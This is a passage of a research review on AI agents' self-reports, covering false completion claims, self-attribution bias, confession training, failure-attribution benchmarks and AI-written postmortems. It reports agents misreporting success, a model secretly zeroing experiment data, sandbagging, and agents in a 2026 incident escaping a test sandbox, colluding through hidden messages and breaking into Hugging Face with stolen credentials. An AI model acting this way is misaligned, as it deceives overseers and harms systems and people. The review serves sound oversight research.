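Much simpler programs did better than the judges. They counted words and pairs of words in the trajectory and learned from runs with known outcomes which ones tended to go with a false claim. On tasks they hadn't seen in training, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. However, they had trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the judges had none. When a program trained on airline conversations assessed retail ones, or the other way round, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. Between 50 and 100 labelled examples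 of each kind from the new domain brought it back to around 0.8.

The study also reports that a word-counting program catches 72% of false successes when it flags 10% of runs for a person to check, while the best judge catches 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because its test cases included far more false successes. The published figures for precision, the share of flagged runs that really are false successes, imply that they made up about 45% of the judge's cases and about 7% of the program's. Even a perfect judge would have caught less than a quarter of them by flagging only 10% of its cases. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix, and the programs still do clearly better, at 0.83 against 0.64 for the judge. But half of the program's flags were false alarms when it flagged 10% of runs. Rewriting an honest admission of failure in a confident style also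 changed the result in 20 to 25% of cases, for both programs and judges.

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge that compared agents' claims with their tool calls could generally spot the false ones. In one case, an agent wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook. The judge found no attachment in the tool call and marked the criterion as failed. Confident wording has less influence on a check this specific. Early detection is worthwhile because agents may act on their own mistaken reports. In the same evaluation, one agent reported a travel booking as complete without verifying it, then put the unconfirmed flights into a real calendar.

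### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, or the tau2-bench count, with models released since mid-2026. Related measurements, mostly on different kinds of task, give conflicting results.

The least encouraging results come from *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control robot arms in 30 simulated tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents had to decide when they had finished. Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82% of its failed runs and Astra in 71%. Of all completion claims, 26% of Opus 5.5's and 22% of Astra's were false.

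In many of these cases, the agent had enough evidence to see that it had failed. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the last images that the agent had received. The judge recognised 70% of Opus 5.5's false claims and 81% of Astra's as failures, and for Astra the judge was the same model in a new session. Astra had made 92% of its false claims without looking at the scene again. So part of the problem is that agents stop checking, which is easier to fix than an inability to see the fault. The judge's figures don't include its false alarms on successful runs, though.

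An agent that succeeds more often doesn't necessarily judge its own work better. When Bai and colleagues let Claude write short programs instead of choosing one movement at a time, its success rate on a subset of tasks rose from 58% to 76%, but the share of failures that it claimed as successes also rose, from 71% to 86%. The counts are small, with 27 false claims in 38 failures before the change and 19 in 22 after it. The robot's owner would have received fewer false claims overall, but would have been even less likely to hear about a failure when one happened.

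GPT-6 Astra reported its failures much more accurately in *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark. It correctly reported failure in 70% of its failed attempts and falsely claimed success in 15% (3 of 20). Claude Opus 5, tested in two different harnesses, falsely claimed success in 34% and 27% of its failures. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, tools and ways of ending a run, so it isn't clear why Astra did so much worse on the first. Because Astra's rate of false claims was 71% on one benchmark and 15% on the other, it makes little sense to quote a single rate for the model, and anyone who wants to rely on an agent's reports has to measure their accuracy in their own harness.

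Newer models can also underrate themselves. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then graded their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that earned less than 50.

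That is only weak evidence of progress, because Opus 5 averaged about 97% on these tasks, which left it little room to overrate itself. Its estimate is more informative on a task where it did badly. Opus 5 and Sol both tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, and both recognised that it had gone poorly. But they still estimated their scores at about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

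Predictions made before starting a task are also still too high, at least among open models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of solving command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder benchmark, but not by enough.

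A model's internal activity may also contain information about its success that its stated confidence leaves out. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple predictors on the internal activity of three small, older open models working on programming and database tasks. These predictors forecast success better than methods based on the models' output. It is unknown whether this holds for current frontier models, and customers who can only reach a model through its provider can't inspect its internal activity.

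For now, an agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of coding agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Sol, for example, vouched for a final program that differed from every version it had run.

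## Why do systems judge their own work leniently?

An agent that wrongly reports a refund as paid may be favouring its own work, or it may never have seen the bank's rejection. Its training may have rewarded reports that look good over accurate ones. It may also know that the payment failed and say otherwise. Any of these causes can produce the same false report, and several can act at once. But they need different remedies, and experiments that change one thing at a time can help separate them.

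| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias from authorship | Whose work it appears to be, with the work itself unchanged | The verdict gets harsher when the work appears to be someone else's |
| Missing information | The evidence the reviewer has | The reviewer finds the fault once it has the missing record |
| Training that rewards good-looking reports | What the training rewards | The model admits more faults after training that rewards only honesty |
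| Deliberate misreporting | How directly someone asks | The model discloses a fault it had concealed, and its earlier actions show that it knew |

### The same work in two places

The most direct evidence on authorship comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Self-attribution bias is the tendency of a model to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The researchers asked models to rate work for correctness or risk, and varied where the work appeared in the conversation. In the baseline condition, the work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" condition, it appeared in the model's own last message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model did the work and rated it in a single message.

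The main experiments used four coding and tool-use datasets. In one, models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, and the official tests showed which patches worked. In another, comments planted in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, led the models to write insecure patches. The third simulated computer use with threats such as phishing emails, and the fourth simulated an office where the model could leak confidential documents. The paper counts ten models but lists eleven, and the newest are from August 2025.

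Every model showed the bias on at least one dataset, though not on all of them. When GPT-5 rated its own SWE-bench patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The bias raised the scores of failing patches more than those of working ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't restore the separation.

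In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Khullar and colleagues kept only patches that contained a vulnerability, so every approval was a miss. The strong reviewer in the earlier calculation had a miss rate of 5%, which a fivefold increase would raise to 25%. If its false alarm rate stayed the same, the chance of a fault after a no-change verdict would rise from 2.3% to about 11%.

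In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline, but at 0 when the conversation presented the leak as the model's own action. Ratings also reversed in the other direction, but five to ten times less often.

Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to its scores. Khullar and colleagues took the baseline format and told the model that it had written the insecure patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other. Scores shifted much more when the model had actually just produced the patch in the same conversation. They attribute this to commitment, meaning that a model that has produced a patch goes on to judge it in a way that fits, whereas reading "you wrote this" in a new conversation doesn't create that commitment.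 This is plausible, but they leave the mechanism inside the models to future work. A reader in the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias* also wondered how much of the effect comes from the steps that led up to the patch, and how much from the patch appearing twice.

Stated authorship has mattered more in other experiments. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers. All seven abandoned their answers more often when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, by 7.1 percentage points on average. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar effect on moral questions, strong in older models and much weaker in five newer ones. These models had to decide what they thought, and an earlier opinion may count as a reason in that decision, but much less so in deciding whether a patch has a security hole.

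Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated code for harm, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either. If haste were the cause, it should have. The extra reasoning starts from the same conversation, where the patch already appears as the model's own work, so it can be used to defend the patch as easily as to test it. The bias did weaken in some cases, possibly because a long stretch of reasoning made the situation less like rating something the model had just written.

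### Why a test on fixed examples can mislead

A developer testing a self-monitor will probably insert good and bad patches into the conversation as if the model had written them, then measure how well the model rates them. Khullar and colleagues found that this test can miss the bias. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-attributed formats, but was about 0.9 when it rated its own patches. A developer who relied on the test would therefore overestimate the monitor, and any threshold chosen using the inserted patches would let through more bad work than planned.

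Tests on fixed examples can reveal the bias. The computer-use scenarios were all prepared in advance, and ratings still shifted when the conversation attributed the actions to the model. But a monitor that does well on fixed examples may still be lenient, so the test has to include work that the model has just produced.

An easy remedy for this bias is to put the work into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Developers are tempted to ask a follow-up question instead, because it is simpler and can reuse computation from the main conversation. The refund shop's nightly review already runs in a fresh session, so authorship bias probably explains little of its no-change verdicts. The bias matters more when the agent claims, at the end of a customer's conversation, that the refund went through. The size of the effect in real work is uncertain, because Khullar and colleagues used simple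 prompts and didn't study long sessions with many turns.

### Near-perfect on one benchmark, near chance on another

The baseline AUROC of 0.99 seems hard to reconcile with the results of Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers scored only 0.51 to 0.58 after reading finished patches. Those reviewers also worked in separate sessions, so a shared conversation can't explain their low scores.

The two studies' results probably differ because of the patches themselves. AUROC depends on how different the good and bad cases look. Khullar and colleagues gave the model the relevant files and had it write each patch in a single pass. They chose problems that an older and weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve, but these may still be easy for GPT-5 to judge. Kaddour and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro, where an agent could work for about 15 minutes on changes across several files. An agent with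 that much time can repair the faults it notices, so the remaining failures are mostly ones it can't see. A reviewer built on the same model may therefore catch nearly all the crude failures but do no better than guessing on the subtle ones. Giving one reviewer both sets of patches would test this explanation.

The 0.99 may also not generalise far. In the discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a researcher who works on self-reports noticed that nearly all the models rated GPT-5's patches below those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and asked whether the tasks were too easy or the ratings carried little information. For long agent tasks, the result from Kaddour and colleagues is the safer guide.

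### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

Two older findings, self-preference and self-recognition, are easy to confuse with self-attribution bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defined self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or people, and self-recognition as the ability to tell which texts are its own. A model could in principle prefer its own style without recognising it. But when Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries changed accordingly, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause.

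Self-preference is a choice between different texts, so some of it may be deserved. In the small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but GPT's patches also succeeded more often in the main experiment, and Gemini preferred them too. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate deserved self-preference from bias. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, because their answers were better. The harmful part was concentrated in cases where the model's own answer was wrong. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but favoured them more heavily. Self-attribution bias can't be deserved in this way, because the work is identical in both conditions and only its place in the conversation changes.

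The self-correction blind spot is a failure to fix an error rather than a generous rating. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then checked whether the model still reached the right result. The blind spot is the relative drop in the model's success rate when the error is in its own answer. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

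That figure comes from planted errors, so it isn't an estimate of how often models overlook their own mistakes. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They could therefore have fixed at least that share originally, but may not have known enough to fix the rest.

The leniency seems to come largely from training examples. Ordinary training sets contain almost no passages where a writer corrects their own mistake, while sets written by reasoning models are full of them. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason showed little or no blind spot, so it is probably a minor problem for current agents.

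The evidence suggests that the blind spot and self-attribution bias are separate problems, even though both depend on whose turn contains the text. The blind spot is large for planted errors and nearly disappears in reasoning models, whereas self-attribution bias persists in reasoning models and is strongest for work the model actually produced.

### Faults that leave no trace

A new conversation can't help a reviewer that lacks the relevant facts, but supplying those facts might. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested a similar idea by estimating an agent's chance of success from its past experience instead of its stated confidence. In AppWorld's simulated apps, where a failed run often looks clean, the stated confidence of four models had an average AUROC of 0.72. Estimates from retrieved experience reached 0.86 without retraining. For the refund shop, useful experience would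 include which past refunds later led to complaints.

Sometimes the information is available and the agent doesn't look for it. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" while trying to improve a learning algorithm, when its average score was about 17 and the existing method's was 3,395. It made optimistic statements after changing code or launching a new job, without first comparing its results with the existing method's. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or too little training time and kept tuning a method that didn't work. A required comparison with the existing method would have exposed the first agent's poor results, whoever reviewed the run.

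Missing information tends to make reviews lenient because the agent has already fixed the faults it could see, so a reviewer with the same information finds little to report. But a reviewer that can't tell good patches from bad ones, and knows that about a third succeed, should give each a one-in-three chance. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%. Missing information can explain an AUROC near 0.5, but the optimism needs another explanation, such as ignorance of the true success rate or training that favours confident reports.

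### Rewards for reports that look good

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A single score usually combines correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) argues that this mixture can favour answers that merely look good. For example, some datasets reward guessing confidently more than admitting uncertainty.

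As a remedy, OpenAI proposes a second output, called a confession, with its own reward. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report with three parts: the instructions and goals the answer should have met, an analysis of whether it met each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate grader scores only the report's honesty. This score never affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on the task is not penalized for admitting it.

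*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose an honest solution to a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. Even if a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, a true confession gets more reward on average if the grader accepts it more than half the time. This is likely because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

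OpenAI tested this by training a model against a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and it learned to print "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. The grader became less accurate at spotting such failures as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all of its failures. In this experiment, changing what the report was rewarded for made it more honest without improving the work.

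OpenAI's main result is that a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to confess had an average "false negative" probability of 4.4% in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI defines this as the chance that the model both fails to comply and doesn't confess, so it is a share of all answers. The miss rate, which is the share of faulty answers that the model concealed or overlooked, is higher. It would be 22% if 20% of the answers were faulty, and about 9% if half were.

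Almost all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. A reward for honesty can't fix these cases, because the model has detected nothing to report. They are problems of missing information, and they matter most when judging a no-change verdict.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it became more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective instead of saying that it wasn't sure. Results seemed to get worse on the test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

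The theory behind confessions also works less well for clean reports than for admissions. A grader can check one admitted fault quickly. But *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, objects that checking the claim "this is fine" is as hard as checking the original work. Training can therefore teach a model to admit faults that a grader can verify, while giving it much less guidance on when a no-change verdict is justified.

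Confessions also use the conversation format in which Khullar and colleagues found leniency, because the model reports on its own previous message. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in that format because the model can still draw on the internal activity that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. A fresh session removes much of the authorship bias but also loses that access. Which matters more is unknown and could well differ between tasks. A shop could try both formats on refunds with known outcomes.

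Newer work suggests that models can leave things out of a report even when they have already acknowledged them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) studied whether models say that a user's suggestion influenced their answer. One model had been trained to acknowledge such influence in its reasoning. Its acknowledgements had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50, which is chance, in its final answers. The model evidently had information that it didn't pass on to the user, so a lack of information can't explain the gap. Showing that a reward for presentable answers caused it would still require an experiment that varies the reward.

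Models also describe their general conduct favourably. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked them to predict how often they would behave in various harmful ways, and how often a generic AI agent would. Across six tests, the predictions about themselves were lower by 0.15 on average. The predictions about a generic agent were at least as accurate. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs repeating. The shop's owner could still easily use the idea by asking how often an agent with these tools would skip an identity check, without saying that the question is about the reviewer itself.

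### Deliberate misreporting

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) counts a false report as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A wrong "done" message is therefore not enough to show that the model lied, and neither is a confession that leaves out a mistake the model never noticed. Showing that it lied requires separate evidence of what it knew, such as its reasoning, an action that makes sense only if it knew, or a later disclosure.

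In a 2026 test by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on a research pipeline for an experiment it objected to. It secretly replaced some of the data the experiment needed with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when asked directly to attest to what it had done. The model had made the change itself, so missing information can't explain the false impression. Several other models also made unauthorised changes but reported them. The test shows that deliberate concealment is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary work such as refunds.

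Training can make models disclose more under questioning. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) fine-tuned models to report honestly on themselves, then questioned them about hidden objectives. The models' answers identified those objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of reports that are correct, and 1 is perfect. A comparison model without this training lied under the same questioning and scored 0. The trained models also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of their objectives.

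Direct questions are therefore worth asking, especially about specific acts. "Did you change any data or settings that the task didn't require?" is harder to answer evasively than "Did everything go well?" But Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions people think to ask. Reading the model's reasoning can reveal problems that no one thought to ask about.

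## Can an AI-written postmortem be trusted to say what went wrong?

Explaining a failure is harder than admitting one. The shop's agent might honestly report that it paid a refund it shouldn't have, but blame the customer's confusing message when the fault is in the program that loads the policy. If the owner acts on that postmortem, the loader stays broken while the problem appears to be solved.

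Researchers have mostly tested one narrow part of writing a postmortem, which is using the full record of a run to find the step that caused it to fail. These tests start with runs that are known to have failed, so they leave out undetected failures.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a widely used test called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems. Each system was a team of agents trying to answer a real-world question with tools such as a web browser. An algorithm had assembled every team except Magentic-One, a more polished system that people had built by hand and that had longer runs. A language model read the record of each failure and had to name the agent responsible and the exact step where it went wrong. The model either read the whole record at once, went through it step by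 step until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the record that seemed to contain the mistake.

The first results, from May 2025, were poor, and some methods did worse than guessing. At best, the models named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On Magentic-One's runs, no method found more than 8.8% of the right steps.

Identifying what went wrong is hard partly because an early error can look harmless even when it leads to obvious problems later. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked on the wrong thing at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and went wrong again while trying to recover. A reviewer looking for the most suspicious step will probably choose one of the recovery attempts, although the wrong click caused them all.

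*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing such errors to their source. Before looking at what the agents did, a model writes down how the task should go, using the task description, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the agents' reasoning or tool results. This matters because a run can be perfectly consistent after an early error, as the refund shop's runs are. The model then marks steps that depart from the expected course and works out which of them only build on an earlier mistake. For the three steps most likely to be the source, it checks whether correcting the step would have led to the right answer.

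In June 2026, the best versions of this method found 46.0% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-built teams' runs and 29.1% in Magentic-One's. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that by October the newest large models got similar results when simply asked to find the step. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also matched these results by analysing a small open model's internal activity as it read the record.

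| Method | Right step, algorithm-built teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues, best versions | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, small open model | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain request | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain request | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, plain request | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The order of the rows means little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so the gap between Sol and Opus 4.8 on Magentic-One is only four runs. The other researchers also used different samples. Together, the results suggest that the best current methods find the faulty step about half the time in short runs and about a third of the time in longer ones. Guessing would succeed about once in nine tries on the short runs and once in 29 on the long ones, so the models' answers are useful leads.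 But an owner who always repaired whichever step the model identified would often repair the wrong thing.

A model can also identify the right agent but the wrong action. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of Magentic-One's failures, more than twice as often as it named the right step. Results on Who&When may not carry over to other systems. On TraceElephant, a separate benchmark, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method found only 36% of the faulty steps in one set of runs and 23% in another.

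Models may have more information about the cause of a failure than they put in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple predictors on the internal activity of small open models. In runs by algorithm-built teams, the predictor for Qwen 7B found the step labelled as the error 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best way of asking the model. The predictor had an advantage because it had learned from labelled failures and the model had seen none. Some of the gap could come from the predictor learning where the labelled errors usually fall.

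### Why people can dispute the decisive step

All these scores depend on the labels being right, and people find the task hard too. Zhang and colleagues call a step decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours applying this definition, reading the records and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

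Agreement among experts doesn't establish what would have happened, though. That would take repeated reruns of the task with the suspect step corrected.

When several steps are decisive, the rule is to blame the earliest. Suppose the shop's agent loads the shortened policy at step 1 and pays a final-sale refund at step 6. Either loading the full policy or refusing the refund would have prevented the payment, so step 1 gets the blame under the rule. But if the owner can't repair the loader until next week, a postmortem that recommended a check just before the payment would be more useful.

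Other failures have no single decisive step. If the agent refunds the wrong amount to the wrong account, correcting only one of the mistakes still leaves the customer without a proper refund. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. The Who&When labels identify only one step per failure, so a model that correctly found both mistakes would still have to choose one.

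A postmortem can name the right step without adequately explaining what went wrong. "The agent loaded the policy at step 1" identifies the right place in the record, but the owner needs to know that the loader drops the second page. A test in which a model has to name only an agent and a step can't measure whether the model would have found that fault.

### Plausible causes without evidence

Written postmortems have to supply the missing explanation. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this in *CloudIR-Bench*, using real incidents at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Each model read an incident's title and a short summary, with anything that gave away the cause removed, and then had to state the root cause. The researchers compared 375 of the answers by hand with the causes the companies' engineers had published.

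Only 99 answers (26.4%) were right, and just seven of those were precise. Of the wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 contained faulty reasoning. The researchers hand-checked answers from GPT-4.1 and two open models, which are all now old and had no access to logs. Current agents that can search logs should do better, so 26.4% isn't a useful estimate of their accuracy.

The models' willingness to name a cause without enough evidence is more worrying. When they had only a summary, they should often have said that the evidence was insufficient, but they did so in just 16 of 375 cases.

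Their inventions were also hard to spot. In one incident, Google customers couldn't attach files to support requests. The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model's output gave the cause as a problem with the "backend service, API, or database handling file uploads". This reads like a diagnosis but mostly repeats the symptom and lists parts that could have failed.

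That answer still scored high on the usual automatic metrics, which measure how closely a text resembles the correct one. Both texts mentioned users and file uploads and followed the common pattern "this happened because of that". Tran and colleagues warn that a model can score well by describing the symptom accurately, even if it gets the cause wrong. A company that graded its agents' postmortems by their resemblance to good human ones would have the same problem.

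Published causes are also limited by what engineers choose to disclose. Tran and colleagues considered nine cloud services for the benchmark but dropped three because most of those services' reports gave too little detail about causes and repairs. Many reports from the other six contained only a notice that the issue was over. Anyone who trains or tests an agent on public postmortems therefore relies on the minority of incidents that companies chose to explain.

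### Evidence that remains useful after the diagnosis fails

An AI-written report is more useful when the AI has access to logs, even if the report's conclusion is wrong. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Westermo, a company that tests its network devices every night. When a test fails, an engineer normally searches the logs of several devices to find out why. The researchers gave that job to agents running GPT-5.4, which collected the logs and wrote reports with a root cause, a confidence level, supporting evidence and suggested next steps. Six practitioners then judged reports on two real failures.

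Their ratings varied widely, but they repeatedly named the evidence section as one of the most valuable parts. It directed them to relevant log entries before they had judged the proposed cause, and the entries remained useful if they rejected it. An engineer can check a quoted log entry in a minute, while testing a causal claim may take a day. Some of the quoted timestamps were wrong, though, which made the entries hard to find.

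Participants said that a plausible but wrong diagnosis could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. One worried about being told that something looks normal, because "then you might not even think about looking there". Such a report is a verdict that one part of the system needs no change, and if it is wrong, the engineer may miss the fault.

The stated confidence levels were little help, because nobody had compared them with results and the engineers couldn't tell what they meant. Jansson and colleagues also produced 120 reports, 30 per failure from a single agent and 30 per failure from a team of agents, and measured how often the reports reached the same conclusion. The single agent was more consistent, but as the researchers point out, it might have been repeating the same mistake. They had no independently established cause to compare the reports with,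 so the study can't show how often either design was right. With two failures and six participants, it is also too small to support general claims about accuracy. Its practical lesson about evidence is still convincing, because it doesn't depend on whether the diagnoses were correct.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

The largest test of AI-assisted investigation so far followed a real security incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, when its agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat.

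Two long reports appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and an outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| | METR's report | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher | OpenAI, with advice from outside firms including the security company CrowdStrike |
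| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards | From 8 May, through the incident and the response |
| Questions | What the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they hid their actions | What happened, why safeguards failed and what OpenAI will change |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's own staff, systems and records |
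| Left out | How the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards worked and whether the planned repairs are adequate | A continuing review of how OpenAI responds to alignment incidents |

METR had more freedom than an ordinary contractor but less than an accident investigator. It took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

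METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher, but few investigators disclose this kind of influence.

The two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other and are more useful for what each adds. OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own report. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

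OpenAI's main addition is a history of missed warnings, which Axios reported under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing this again. The on-call staff had this evidence when they gave a no-change verdict, advising that there was no need to stop the run.

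A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They closed the weaknesses the agents had used and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages. The repair had closed the route the agents took without addressing why they had looked for one. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet grasped the significance of the agents' messages. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

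People can miss a root cause even when no AI is involved. But OpenAI could reconstruct these decisions afterwards only because its staff had left records outside the agents' transcripts. Analyzing the transcripts alone would not have revealed the decisions.

### An AI reader of AI transcripts

METR's three investigators had six days on site, and a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read), so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents, which often managed other agents, searched for patterns, picked out passages for the investigators to read, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR tried to check samples by hand, but the passages made little sense without their context, so it had to trust the agents to a substantial extent.

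The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read the material in the time available.

A more systematic problem was that Sol often "uncritically adopt[ed] the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it a harmless-looking description. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change, even though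 those agents were taking part in the same attack.

METR doesn't explain why Sol was so credulous. A transcript contains the agent's reasons for each action but usually no objections to them, so a summary that follows it closely will tend to reflect the agent's point of view. The judges in the tau2-bench study similarly rated runs more highly when the agents sounded successful. Rafi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having their model work out the expected course of a task before it saw the agents' reasoning. METR got somewhat better results by changing its prompts, but still warns that its report may be too charitable to the agents and may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated they were.

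METR also couldn't rule out that Sol had deceived it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol, so the model was helping to investigate an incident in which other copies of it had taken part. Those copies had cooperated extensively in activity they knew was unwanted, and METR worried that reading so many examples of agents colluding could make Sol more likely to do the same. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught one. Nobody measured how often its checks would detect a misleading summary, so finding no lies is weak evidence that there were none.

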